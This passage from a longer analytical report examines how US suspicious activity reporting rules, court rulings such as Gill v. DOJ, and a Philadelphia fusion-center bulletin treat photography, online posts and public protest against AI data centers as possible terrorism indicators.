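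The word "articulable" sets some limit, since an officer has to put the concern into words and cannot just report a bad feeling. The rest of the definition is loose. The concern need only be that the behavior *may* indicate planning. "Pre-operational planning" includes activities associated with "terrorist operations generally," so photographing a building could qualify because terrorists have done it before, even if the observer has no particular plot in mind.

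A reasonable observer's concern can also depend on what the observer has read. The standard allows officers and analysts to take account of "specific or general threat bulletins." The program manager's office rejected a proposal, made during the revision, that analysts judge a possible link to terrorism only from the behavior in the report, because this would have stopped them from using bulletins and other intelligence. There are good reasons for that decision, since a report of a man asking about delivery trucks is more worrying if police know of a plot involving delivery trucks. But it also means that once officers have read in a document like Northern Virginia's that extremists may be scouting data centers, a person with a camera outside one becomes somewhat more suspicious, although the person has done nothing different.

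### When a photograph becomes reportable

Seven of the sixteen categories count as crimes: threats, intrusion, misrepresentation, theft, sabotage, cyberattack and dangerous aviation activity, although the aviation activity may not break any aviation rule. The other nine may be lawful. They are the three remaining Northern Virginia items, plus eliciting information, recruiting or financing, stockpiling materials, acquiring expertise, collecting weapons, and incidents specific to one industry.

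The standard acknowledges that these nine activities are not inherently criminal and may be constitutionally protected, so it requires a report to include additional facts or circumstances. A report containing only "male photographed data center" should not meet the standard.

For photography, the added facts mostly concern how the pictures are taken, which must be unusual or furtive in a way that would make a reasonable person suspect terrorism or another crime. The Nationwide SAR Initiative sheet mentions pictures of little-used entrances, guards at work, perimeter fencing and security cameras. In one of its two examples, a man crouched in the back of an SUV to film a National Guard center and sped off when a passerby approached. In the other, a woman hid in bushes to photograph chemical storage tanks and ran from a port police officer. In both examples, the hiding and fleeing are far more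 suspicious than the use of a camera.

The examples of observation are less convincing. In one, a man walked through a shopping mall filming at waist level and became nervous when he noticed the guards watching him. He said he was making the video for his brother. His camera also held footage of a public train system and zoomed-in photos of a bus. A guard could reasonably ask about this odd behavior, but many people get nervous when guards stare at them.

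The program manager's office drew these examples from actual reports that analysts had accepted. They are good evidence of what passes the test, but the sheet does not include the outcome of any case, so they are not evidence that the test finds terrorists.

The standard says that race, ethnicity, gender, national origin, religion, sexual orientation and gender identity must not be "factors creating suspicion," though a report may record them to identify someone. Political opinion is not among the examples. The phrase "factors such as" means the rule could cover it, but the sentence does not explicitly ban treating opposition to a data center as suspicious. A footnote offers some protection by telling analysts not to presume why a person acted in a certain way, and to rely on behavior or documented circumstances.

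Another footnote fits poorly with these safeguards. It describes all sixteen behaviors as "criminal in nature," some because they are crimes anyway and others because people engage in them to further a terrorist operation. By that reasoning, observation is criminal if the observer is a terrorist, but people who see someone watching a data center don't know whether that person is one.

### From the fence to the FBI

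Suppose a guard sees a man watching a data center through binoculars. If the report goes all the way, it passes through five stages:

1. The guard reports the man to the police, a fusion center or a federal office. Members of the public can do the same. The Virginia Fusion Center's *Do you know the signs of terrorism-related suspicious activity?* has an online form on which contact details are optional.
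2. An officer makes initial inquiries and writes the SAR. A supervisor reviews it, though how thoroughly depends on the department. Small agencies may forward most of their reports, while big cities may have counterterrorism staff who filter them.
3. A trained analyst, usually at a fusion center, compares the report with the sixteen behaviors and searches databases for links to other suspicious or criminal activity.
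4. If the report fits a category, the analyst uses professional judgment to decide whether, in context, it has a "potential nexus to terrorism." A second reviewer may have to approve the decision.
5. The analyst's agency uploads the report to eGuardian, the FBI's unclassified system for sharing such reports. Participating agencies around the country can now read it. A copy goes into Guardian, the FBI's classified counterpart, and the FBI carries out an assessment, its lowest level of inquiry.

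The FBI then records the result in eGuardian, where the other agencies can see it. This is sensible because a department that reads the report about the man with binoculars can also see that he was birdwatching.

SARs can come from private companies as well as police. The standard's examples of an organization that originates a SAR include a security firm guarding a power plant. According to ACLU of Northern California's *Gill v. DOJ (Challenge to Federal Suspicious Activity Reporting)*, the government also trained private entities to collect this information. A data center's security contractor can therefore start a report on someone who is campaigning against the data center. Even guards acting in good faith have an incentive to report too much, since they are more likely to be blamed for ignoring a bomber than for reporting a harmless photographer.

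Fusion-center analysts are supposed to screen out bad reports. A training presentation posted by Crime Stoppers USA (2018) told them to check for privacy problems, such as information that was wrong or had been collected illegally or inappropriately. If an analyst cannot find a potential link to terrorism, the report stays out of the shared repository, but the fusion center may keep it in its own files under its own rules or pass it to the FBI under a different legal authority.

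How long agencies keep an accepted report is disputed. The complaint in *Gill et al v. Department of Justice et al* (Justia) alleged that SARs stay in federal databases for up to 30 years, even after the FBI finds no link to terrorism. Judge Richard Seeborg repeated the allegation but noted that the plaintiffs' exhibits suggested that reports without a validated link would not be accessible through the sharing network, and that there were procedures for removing unfounded information. Both accounts could be right, because a report can be removed from the shared system but remain in an FBI file. The 2015 standard leaves retention to a mix of federal, state and local policies, so the period may differ between Virginia and Ohio, for example.

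### A resident photographs the generators

In a hypothetical case, a woman lives near a data center that has applied to expand. Before the county zoning hearing, she takes a dozen pictures through the fence from the sidewalk to show the board how close the backup generators are to her street. When a guard asks what she is doing, she tells him about the hearing, but he still calls the police.

Her pictures fit the subject matter of the photography category because a data center is a facility. They also show perimeter fencing and perhaps a security camera, both of which the official sheet mentions. But the category covers only pictures taken in an unusual or surreptitious manner, and she stood in plain view in daylight. She also gave an explanation that an analyst can check against the county's calendar. No articulable concern remains, so the officer should not write a SAR, and if he does,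 the analyst should reject it.

If she had refused to talk to the guard, the outcome should have been the same, because people on a public sidewalk have no duty to explain themselves to a private security guard. But the officer would have had less to put in the report and could easily have written that the "subject was evasive."

Now suppose she is more thorough. The noise is worst at night, so she comes back on three evenings at about eleven and parks across the road with her lights off. She writes down when the generators start and stop. Because the county requires a minimum distance between generators and houses, she also paces out the distance from the fence to the nearest porch.

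A citizen gathering evidence about a data center for a public hearing can behave a good deal like someone in the observation category. Her interest is prolonged, and the category's examples include taking notes and trying to measure distances. The category exempts "casual" interest, such as a tourist's, and "professional" interest, such as an engineer's, but hers is neither. Preparing more thoroughly for the hearing makes her conduct look more like reconnaissance.

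A careful analyst would still reject the report, because a hearing was pending on the matters the woman was recording and a call to the planning office would confirm it. A less careful analyst, or one who had just read a bulletin about extremists scouting data centers, could accept the report without plainly breaking the standard. That analyst would have to explain the decision only in terms of "professional judgment." The woman's name would then be in eGuardian, and an FBI agent might ask her neighbors about her.

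The standard does not change the constitutional limits on stops, frisks and questioning, so an officer can file a report about someone he has no right to detain. The *Gill* lawsuit was about this gap between the rules for reporting people and the rules for detaining them.

### Reasonable suspicion and *Gill v. Department of Justice*

A Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, sets a stricter standard for criminal intelligence databases that police agencies run with federal support. These databases may keep information about a person only if the police reasonably suspect that person of involvement in a crime and the information is relevant to that crime.

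Reasonable suspicion, the Part 23 test, requires specific facts that suggest a particular person is involved in criminal activity. The SAR test requires only behavior that may indicate planning of a kind associated with terrorism. The woman with the notebook might meet the SAR test, but she would almost certainly not meet the Part 23 test, since no fact connects her to any crime.

Five Californians sued in 2014, arguing that the government had to apply the Part 23 test to SARs. In *Wiley Gill v. DOJ* (2019), Judge Milan Smith summarized what had happened to them. The report on Wiley Gill noted his conversion to Islam, his "pious demeanor" and his possible access to a flight simulator game. Tariq Razak had studied the entrances and exits of a train station. He was waiting there for his mother, according to Courthouse News. Khaled Ibrahim had tried to buy a large number of computers. Prosecutors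 charged none of the five with a crime.

The other two were photographers, and their cases most closely resemble that of someone photographing a data center. Private guards stopped James Prigoff, a professional, from photographing a work of public art near Boston. Several SARs followed, and the FBI visited his home and questioned a neighbor. Aaron Conklin, an amateur, was photographing oil refineries in northern California when private security stopped him. Sheriff's deputies then told him he would go on an "NSA watch list."

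The index to the court record dates the reports on Prigoff to 2004, four years before the first national standard, which accounts of the lawsuit tend to omit. The standard therefore did not cause his treatment, though the case shows what guards and agents may do with a photographer. The government could argue that uniform rules were meant to prevent such treatment.

The government's main defense was that SARs are not criminal intelligence. It argued that criminal intelligence comes from investigating a suspect, while a SAR records a tip that may or may not lead to an investigation. The plaintiffs replied that officers investigate before they write a SAR. Judge Smith called the line between SARs and criminal intelligence "admittedly not always precise." The program's own 2008 privacy analysis had acknowledged that Part 23 might apply to some SARs.

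The government won anyway, first before Judge Seeborg in 2017 and then in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in January 2019. The appeals court decided three points:

- The standard was a final agency action, which meant that courts could review it. The Justice Department had called it voluntary guidance, but it could cut off an agency's access to eGuardian for breaking the rules.
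- The government did not have to invite public comment before adopting it, because analysts kept so much discretion over what to share that the standard did not bind them like a law.
- The choice of a lower test than reasonable suspicion was not arbitrary. Officials had explained that they wanted to collect more than reports of probable crimes, and the court found this consistent with the program's purpose.

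The plaintiffs were worried that analysts had too much freedom to decide who looked like a terrorist. The court cited that same freedom as the reason the public had no right to comment on the rules.

The decision is also narrow, because the plaintiffs brought claims only under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules. They did not argue that the standard was unconstitutional, either in general or as officers had applied it to them, and the judges did not consider whether the reports were accurate or useful. Someone who is reported in eGuardian for photographing a data center could still bring a constitutional claim, although *Gill* makes it harder to challenge the standard itself.

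### Why most reports would be false alarms

Even a good indicator performs badly if the thing it indicates is very rare. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 20,000 people photograph data centers in a region in one year, and that two of them are planning an attack. Suppose also that guards report half of the attackers and 5 percent of everyone else, and that analysts accept 90 percent of the reports about attackers and 10 percent of the reports about harmless people.

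| Invented figures, on average | Planning an attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| People who photograph a data center | 2 | 19,998 |
| People whom guards report | 1 | 1,000 |
| Reports that analysts accept | 0.9 | 100 |

In this example, about 101 reports reach the shared database after two rounds of screening by skilled reviewers, and about 100 of them concern harmless people. The chance that any one report describes an attacker is a little under 1 percent.

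Before any report, the odds that a photographer is an attacker are 1 to 9,999. Guards are ten times as likely to report an attacker as a harmless person, and analysts are nine times as likely to accept a report about an attacker as one about a harmless person. Together, these two steps raise the odds by a factor of 90, to about 1 to 111. Even odds would require a factor of almost 10,000. If there were 20 attackers instead of two, about 11 in 12 of the accepted reports would still be false alarms.

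If someone who photographs a fence also gives a false name and has just bought explosives, each added fact makes a threat much more likely, because very few harmless people do all three. Daniel Aguilar, the government's lawyer in *Gill*, made a similar point to the appeals court, saying that an innocent piece of information can be "the missing piece to fill in the complete puzzle," according to Courthouse News.

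He is right in principle, but the pieces have to be reasonably independent. Anyone who photographs generators for a zoning hearing, like the woman in the example, is quite likely to also take notes on them and measure the distance to a house. An analyst who counts these as three separate warning signs will become much too confident.

The reports may be worthwhile even if few of them uncover a real threat. If an assessment only requires an agent to check a county calendar and close the file, a real chance of stopping a bombing may justify a hundred of them. Assessments do more harm if agents question neighbors or the records persist. At 100 false alarms a year, a database that keeps reports for 30 years would eventually hold about 3,000 reports on harmless people in this one imaginary region.

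The example also shows how little the five Northern Virginia items have in common. Very few harmless people try to break into a server hall, so an attempted intrusion is much more informative to an officer than a photograph. Specific threats are also more informative than photographs, though angry language online raises problems of its own. Listing these behaviors side by side gives officers no sense of how much more weight some of them deserve.

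### Reynolds's criticism and the case for the reports

Spencer Reynolds, senior counsel at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that these reports are "incredibly unreliable," that many of them describe vague or harmless conduct, and that the standards for issuing them are permissive. In remarks that Tom's Hardware reprinted, he added that the reports let officers "inject their own biases and see what they want to see in the facts."

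His claim that the standards are permissive is well supported, since the government agreed in court that its test is lower than reasonable suspicion. His point about bias also has support. The officer who wrote about Gill's "pious demeanor" thought a man's piety belonged in a terrorism report, whatever his reasons. Razak's report described him as a male believed to be of Middle Eastern descent. The rules allow that as identification, but it's hard to believe that everyone who studied the exits would have seemed as sinister. Because lawyers chose these cases for a lawsuit, the cases can't show how common such reports are. A guard or officer who sees protesters against data centers as troublemakers may likewise find their photography more sinister than a trade journalist's.

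"Incredibly unreliable" is probably right if it means that most reports have nothing to do with terrorism, which is almost unavoidable because terrorism is so rare. The reports may still be useful, since some attackers do scout their targets. David Headley, an American, filmed sites in Mumbai before gunmen attacked the city in November 2008 and killed more than 160 people. A guard who noticed him and wrote it down would have been doing what the program intends.

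Some of the official sheet's examples are much more alarming than a man in a mall. A city employee found a backpack containing a bomb along the route of a Martin Luther King Day march. Someone else reported a man who had acquired 3,000 pounds of fertilizer and said he was going to "make something go boom." These cases are strong arguments for having an easy way to report danger, but weaker ones for including photography, because both observers had much stronger evidence of danger than the sight of someone with a camera.

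The Pendley case showed that the threat to data centers is real. Data Center Frontier's *Foiled Plot to Attack Amazon Reflects Changing Nature of Data Center Threats* recounts that Seth Pendley told informants his attack could "kill off 70 percent of the Internet." He was relying on an inflated claim about how much traffic passes through Northern Virginia, and cloud customers can arrange for a backup site to take over if one building fails. Such an attack could still kill people in the building. But the evidence in that account is what Pendley told other people about his plan, which is a far better lead than photography.

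*Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a Police1 commentary by a veteran of policing and national security, argues that police departments have neglected the threat of physical attacks. The author cites a Ukrainian drone strike on 8 October that started a fire and suspended operations at a Russian data center housing two of the technology company Yandex's AI supercomputers, though he admits that conditions in the United States are very different. He mostly proposes that police prepare by learning what a facility does, who can authorize emergency access and how they will work with its operator. Police could do all of this without filing reports on residents who take photographs.

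The standard's safeguards, which include two rounds of review, the need for added facts and a ban on using race or religion, would protect many people if everyone followed them. Little audit evidence is available on how often that happens. The Government Accountability Office's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* (2013) found that investigators were making increasing use of suspicious activity reports, but that the office running the program was not measuring what those reports achieved for security.

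How often agents use reports is a poor measure of results, because an agent who spends a morning questioning Prigoff's neighbor has also used a report. A proper evaluation would count how many accepted reports led to a charge or a disrupted plot, how many the FBI closed as harmless, and how these figures differ between categories. If photography reports almost never led to charges or disrupted plots, officials could require stronger additional facts for them without changing the rest of the program. The FBI already records the outcome of each assessment in eGuardian, so it should have much of the data needed.

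## How online posts and public meetings become a threat assessment

The Philadelphia bulletin of 4 December 2025 best shows how analysts get from angry posts to a warning, because The Intercept published it and reporters have quoted its reasoning as well as its conclusions. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, the fusion center inside the city's police department, wrote it. The document is very probably genuine. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media* reported that the paper could not verify it, but five days later the Inquirer opinion column *You hate data centers* (2026) said the paper had since confirmed it.

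### From public sources to a local threat

The analysts named their sources as "online news articles, a journal article, and DHS open-source information reports," none of which is secret. Journalists have quoted no mention of an informant, intercepted message or arrest from the bulletin, so its evidence seems to be what strangers wrote in public. Such material can be very useful, but it is much less reliable for predicting what people are about to do than for learning what they say.

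The list includes no search of social media by the Philadelphia police themselves, although posts make up most of the evidence reporters have quoted. At least one item, a thread on an image board, came from a DHS report. The analysts may have found the others on their own, since the bulletin reproduces images of a blog post and a Facebook meme. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the center "routinely" analyzes publicly available information, but he declined to say whether officers were still following the debate over data centers. His statement was narrower than The Intercept's headline, in which the police "admit" to tracking protected activity critical of AI.

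It matters who found a post, because the same post can appear in several official documents and look like several pieces of evidence. Suppose a teenager writes on an image board that he would like to blow up a server farm. A DHS officer puts the post in an open-source report, a Philadelphia analyst cites that report, and a center in another state cites the Philadelphia document. A police chief who reads all three sees three agencies worried about attacks on data centers, even though they are all relying on the same teenager's post. Nobody has shown that this happened with the Philadelphia posts, but the Philadelphia center did send its bulletin through the national network.

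Pieced together from the quoted passages, the analysts' argument has five steps:

1. Many people online are angry about AI data centers, and some of them write about destroying one.
2. Some of this talk comes from extremists, including anarchists and white supremacists.
3. Domestic violent extremists are therefore "likely interested in targeting" data centers.
4. The Philadelphia area has roughly 16 data centers, and developers have proposed three more.
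5. The area's infrastructure therefore faces a physical and cyber threat.

The first and fourth steps are well supported. The second is weaker because most of the quoted posts are anonymous, and the analysts had to guess who wrote them from where they appeared. They described one source as a blog "popular amongst local anarchist extremist collectives." Writing for a blog that anarchists like does not make someone a domestic violent extremist, since the federal definition requires unlawful violence.

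The biggest leap in the argument is from the third step to the fifth, which infers danger in Philadelphia from interest somewhere in the country. Evidence of a local plan would support that inference, but the analysts, to their credit, acknowledged that they had no specific information about one. Without it, the argument relies only on the presence of data centers in Philadelphia and some people's hatred of data centers online, and it would apply equally to most large American cities.

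### Calls for arson, jokes and a science fiction novel

The posts in the bulletin vary widely in how worrying they are. The image-board thread is the most serious. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* describes a user asking how to disable an entire data center. Others replied with suggestions that included explosives, then discussed how to carry out an attack without getting caught. People who are only venting seldom plan their escape, so an investigator could reasonably want to identify these users. Still, they may have been bored people showing off to each other, which accounts for much of the activity on anonymous image boards.

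Another user wrote of a desire to "burn down" data centers, but the quoted passages include no place, date or accomplice. The Intercept considers this an example of the hyperbole common in online talk about AI. That is probably right, though nobody can be sure from the words alone.

The Facebook meme, whose speaker feels "morally obligated to sabotage" data centers, is even weaker evidence. People copy memes because they find them amusing, and The Intercept found other versions of this one on Facebook and Instagram that had nothing to do with any particular building. But according to the analysts, commenters on the local version discussed a proposed Amazon data center near Berwick, Pennsylvania, about 90 miles from Philadelphia, as a "potential target." No other item in the published accounts names a site. If the analysts described the comments accurately, they had good reason to call the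 police in Berwick.

Gizmodo quotes a second meme, whose speaker claims to bring a "vibe" of explosives and gasoline to data centers. The Inquirer, summarizing the same bulletin, reports that users expressed a desire to visit data centers while carrying explosives. The two outlets may well be describing the same post. If so, a single paraphrase turned a joke with a recognizable format into a statement of intent, and an officer who knew the bulletin only from a colleague's summary would have no way to tell that the original was a joke.

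The reference to *Dune* appears in the title of a post on the Philly Anti-Capitalist blog, which calls for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI." In Frank Herbert's novel and its sequels, the Butlerian Jihad is an ancient revolt in which humans destroyed their thinking machines. Opponents of AI now use the phrase as a half-serious slogan, and by itself it suggests little more than an interest in science fiction. The post goes further, urging readers to "smash the screens" and ending with the word "attack" repeated three times. But it names no target and gives little indication of where to start. Its illustration is a cartoon of an old-fashioned computer stuck with arrows.

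The analysts also wrote that online users had discussed methods including hoax threats, arson, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that the mention of nuclear material made him doubt the quality of the sources. It may have come from CBRN, a stock abbreviation that police use for all four kinds of material. Gizmodo's account of the image-board thread includes one suggestion that involves a chemical, and an analyst who saw it could have used the abbreviation and so warned about all four.

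The U.S. Capitol Police handled similar material more carefully in one respect. Their April 2026 note, as Klippenstein reported, quotes a user who warned that there were "thousands more rounds where this comes from" if politicians kept voting for data centers, and another who thought it "logical" to threaten the politicians who make decisions. The Capitol Police noted that neither comment was an actionable threat, so officers reading the note know roughly how much weight to give the posts. The quoted passages from Philadelphia include no such assessment, so the image-board thread and the cartoon computer appear equally serious.

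Police can also go wrong by dismissing such posts. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023) examined what the FBI and DHS knew before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. It found that the FBI repeatedly played down the overall threat in internal emails, saying it had "identified no credible or verified threat." Meanwhile, DHS analysts had seen comments about using weapons and targeting police officers and the Capitol. On 30 December 2020, DHS staff noted talk of organizing in Virginia and driving to Washington together, armed. Analysts who remember that failure will understandably prefer issuing an unnecessary bulletin to missing a threat.

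But in the posts before the riot, people named a building and discussed how they would travel there, and everyone knew the date. Most of the Philadelphia posts lack such details, which analysts can look for without deciding whether a stranger is joking. By that test, the comments about Berwick deserved a follow-up, the image-board thread deserved an attempt to identify the users, and the memes and the blog post deserved very little attention.

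### What "likely" and "medium confidence" mean

American intelligence agencies have rules for this vocabulary because they have got it badly wrong in the past. An October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction used confidence levels without explaining them, and its main conclusions were false. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to evaluate whether their analysts expressed uncertainty properly. The current rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It ties words to ranges of probability:

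| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood. It depends on the amount and quality of the sources, the logic, and how well the analysts understand the topic. Suppose two people each put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 percent, one using satellite images and a weather model, the other relying on an ache in his knee. They agree on the likelihood, but the first should have much more confidence in the estimate. The second should be ready to abandon his as soon as he sees a forecast.

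ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because readers tend to blend them, and may take "likely, with medium confidence" to mean "fairly likely." The directive does not define high, medium and low confidence, however, and the agencies have never fully agreed on definitions. Medium or moderate confidence usually means that the information is credible and plausible but not good enough, or not well enough corroborated, for high confidence. Many analysts also seem to choose it by default because it is the middle option.

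As a local office, the Philadelphia center did not have to follow the directive, which also exempts purely law enforcement information. Even federal analysts often ignore the percentages. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny share of them used the official scale, and that analysts use "likely" because it works better than a number. So the Philadelphia analysts may have meant a 70 percent probability or just that they thought so.

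ODNI's rules are still a sensible test of the bulletin, because they describe what any reader needs to use a forecast. The first judgment, that extremists are "likely interested" in data centers, does poorly because nobody could show it to be false. The United States surely contains at least one violent extremist who would like to see a data center attacked. If the judgment means only that, it is almost certainly true, and "likely" is too weak. If the analysts meant that such a person lives near Philadelphia, the claim is worth making, but they needed local evidence and had none.

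A second judgment is that extremists "will likely escalate their targeting" of data centers to disable them. "Escalate" implies that the targeting has already begun, but the quoted passages describe only talk. The judgment also has no deadline or definition of escalation, so a single broken window in 2031 might count as a success. A supervisor can check whether about seven in ten forecasts made at 70 percent come true, but couldn't score a forecast this vague.

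The analysts forecast that, in the longer term, extremists will probably use cyberattacks to exploit data centers for information or money. This fits poorly with their subject, extremism, because breaking into servers for money is ordinary theft. Extremists do sometimes steal to fund their activities, but none of the quoted posts is about theft.

The Inquirer reports that the analysts had "medium confidence" in the *potential* for data centers in the region to face physical or cyber threats. It is hard to know what this means. Almost any building could face a threat, so an analyst should have high confidence that the potential exists but may have no idea how large it is. The evidence strongly supports the claim that people online talk about destroying data centers, but offers very little support for the claim that someone will try it near Philadelphia. "Medium" may be an average of the analysts'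 confidence in these two claims, which doesn't help a police chief decide whether to post a car outside a data center.

ODNI also asks analysts to consider other explanations for what they have seen. An obvious one is that people furious about their electricity bills say violent things online and then go to a zoning hearing. This is the most likely explanation for most of the posts, but the analysts don't weigh it in any of the passages reporters have quoted.

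### Protest and complaints as warning signs

The most contested sentence in the bulletin lists indicators of "an increased threat in the short term." The analysts named four:

- "more disruptive First Amendment activity" against AI data centers
- small acts of vandalism
- online calls to boycott or protest against local data centers
- extensive criticism of higher utility bills that result from data centers

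Only vandalism is plainly a crime. Calling for a boycott is lawful, and so is complaining about a bill, which is probably very common in Pennsylvania. "Disruptive First Amendment activity" is less clear, because it could mean chanting outside a council chamber or blocking a construction gate, which police can usually stop even if the motive is political. The analysts counted this activity as a warning sign even though they evidently considered it constitutionally protected, since they named it after the First Amendment.

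An indicator is useful if it is much more common when an attack is coming than when it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in any given season there is a 2 percent chance that someone near Philadelphia is planning to attack a data center. Suppose also that there is a 95 percent chance the public will complain loudly about bills if there is a plot, and a 90 percent chance if there isn't. An analyst who hears the complaints should then raise the estimate from 2 percent to about 2.1 percent. Vandalism at a data center is a stronger indicator. If it has a 50 percent chance of occurring when there is a plot and a 10 percent chance otherwise, seeing it should raise the estimate from 2 percent to a little over 9 percent.

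Analysts could defend the list by arguing that violent people tend to emerge from larger movements. If twice as many people oppose data centers, perhaps twice as many will be willing to burn one. This argument has some merit, but it uses complaints to measure how popular a cause is, so any popular cause would count as a threat. Lawful activity might even indicate a lower risk of violence, because people who organize a boycott or write to a utility regulator still expect somebody to listen, whereas the extremists Lubrano studies have given up on reform.

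The list is also flawed because the analysts had already predicted some of what they told officers to watch for. They wrote that there was "potential for significant pushback" to the three proposed data centers. Any pushback would then count as a sign of increased threat, whether or not anyone was planning violence. The Inquirer's column cites polls for Heatmap, an environmental news site, in which voters were evenly divided on having a data center nearby in September 2025, but about seven in ten were strongly opposed nine months later. An officer who applied the indicators literally would have concluded that the danger around Philadelphia had risen sharply, when the main change was that more people disliked data centers. The quoted passages include no indicators that the threat had fallen.

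### The police reply and Hetznecker's criticism

Gripp defended the center's assessments, saying they are not meant "to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct" and that the center respects people's right to express opinions and engage in peaceful advocacy. Philadelphia police have spoken openly in recent years about monitoring social media to prevent looting, car meetups and gun violence, so the data center bulletin may have seemed routine to them.

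Gripp's statement is accurate on its narrow point, since no quoted passage describes a boycott or a complaint about bills as a crime. But it does not address the main complaint about the bulletin, that the analysts treated lawful speech as a sign that a crime was coming. The indicator sentence explicitly does this. To respect peaceful advocacy, the department could have deleted three of the four indicators and lost almost nothing of value to an officer.

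Hetznecker told The Intercept that the bulletin was "a very dangerous attempt" to present protected activity as "a breeding ground for something more sinister." The indicator sentence supports the substance of his criticism. He is also right that the concerns are popular and legitimate, and the analysts acknowledged that critics had raised environmental and economic objections.

He is less convincing when he suggests that "there may be no threat at all." In the remarks that the two outlets printed, he did not address the image-board thread or the comments about Berwick, which went beyond ordinary criticism. The Indianapolis shooting and the alleged firebombing of Sam Altman's home, about four months after the bulletin, also weaken his suggestion. The Philadelphia analysts did expect trouble, but they expected it at data centers around Philadelphia. Both attacks took place at private homes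 at least hundreds of miles away, so the bulletin would not have directed officers to either location.

Hetznecker also told the Inquirer that the document was another effort to "demonize community opposition," and he called surveillance of people who challenge corporate interests an old police-state strategy. The text does not show why the analysts wrote it. A fusion center that covers every hazard needs material for its bulletins, and a cautious analyst working from a DHS report could have written these three pages without any wish to help Amazon, though the effect on protesters might be the same.

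It is unclear whether the bulletin will frighten people out of speaking. Hetznecker hoped it would not. Karen Feridun, founder of the Facebook group Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance, told the Inquirer's columnist that activists see the monitoring as an attempt to intimidate them. "The more they try to silence us, the louder we'll get," she said. She is a veteran of campaigns against fracking and says law enforcement spied on those too, so she is probably harder to scare than most. People who stay home because of the bulletin are unlikely to contact a newspaper, so press coverage may miss them.

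### Town halls and budget meetings

The documents that WIRED obtained reportedly show agencies monitoring town halls and budget meetings as well as websites. It is unclear from the public account, which is second-hand, whether officers attended the meetings, read the agendas or only copied dates from a calendar.

Police have good reason to pay attention to such meetings. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that local officials have received threats as opposition has grown. If someone threatens a board member a week before a county hearing on an unpopular data center, the county should tell the police.

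Depending on what analysts write down, an officer can arrive at the same public meeting with different ideas about whom to watch. An entry might report that a board member has received a death threat and that the board meets on Tuesday at seven. This treats the meeting as something to protect, which benefits everyone in the room, including opponents. Another entry might report that opponents of a data center plan to attend Tuesday's budget meeting. This makes the residents the subject of the warning, though they have done nothing except exercise a right that the meeting exists to serve.

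According to the introduction to Hedges's interview with Boguslaw, the list of suspicious activities is long and includes some "that could easily be carried out by peaceful protesters." The Philadelphia indicators support this. A resident who spoke at length about her electricity bill at a budget meeting, to loud applause, would have met one of them and perhaps two. The quoted passages don't indicate that analysts wanted her name, and counting angry speakers is less intrusive than keeping a file on any of them. But if an agency treats criticism of electricity bills as an indicator, someone has to monitor public comments for it.

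Analysts elsewhere have listed public meetings in bulletins about opponents of license-plate cameras, so the practice is not limited to AI. Police can also justify it easily, because public meetings are open to anyone and officers don't need a warrant to attend.

### SITE Intelligence and other private monitoring

Private firms supply some of the information used in threat assessments. The WIRED documents reportedly include alerts from SITE Intelligence, a company that tracks extremists online and sells its findings to governments and businesses. SITE flagged calls for violence against the AI industry. It also reportedly flagged a video by More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization that covers workers and corporate power. By the same account, the video contained no call for violence.

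SITE's analysts may have included the video because they noticed extremists sharing it or threats in the comments beneath it. A good alert would then make clear that the video itself was ordinary journalism, but it is impossible to tell whether SITE's did without seeing it. If it did not, officers would have received a news report in the same stream as calls for arson and had to work out the difference themselves.

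Like the guards at a data center, a monitoring firm has an incentive to report too much. It also has a financial motive, because reporting a quiet week gives its customers a reason to cancel. SITE may still spot a real threat before the police do, but an agency that receives one of its alerts should treat it as a lead and keep in mind that the firm is paid to find them.

AI companies also do their own monitoring, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case. Its job advertisement *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* lists duties that include tracking "geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism, insider risk" and the targeting of AI companies by foreign states. Another advertisement, *Protective Intelligence Analyst*, which a jobs site took down in April 2026, was for someone to watch social media and web forums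 for threats and build relationships with law enforcement agencies. The advertisements do not show which activists, if any, the company's security staff have tracked or what they have written about them.

Boguslaw, writing in *The American Prospect* in September 2026, argued that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. His main example comes from a podcast in which a security manager at the company recalled that a contractor, Samdesk, had given about an hour's warning that a protest in a major city was starting early. The warning let the security team bring an executive into a hotel by a service entrance. The quoted remarks do not indicate that the protest was related to AI, and a company in another industry might have taken the same precaution.

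An Anthropic manager described the goal as moving from reactive work to "proactive and predictive and preventative threat engagement and management." Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic did not answer his questions before publication, but according to *Anthropic nella bufera*, on the Italian site TecnoAndroid, it later denied that it was building a predictive system to surveil activists or had ever said that it was. The company described the work as ordinary physical security and activism as one of many risks that such a team follows. The manager used the word "predictive," but he was talking about threats in general, and the published evidence does not show a system aimed at activists.

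Anthropic's reports to the police better illustrate how private monitoring could feed an official assessment. The company told *The Wall Street Journal* that it tracks worrying behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process," and the paper found that security staff had already been tracking several people involved in incidents the company reported. This suggests that the process sometimes picks out the right people, but we can't judge how often without also knowing how many people the company tracked who never did anything.

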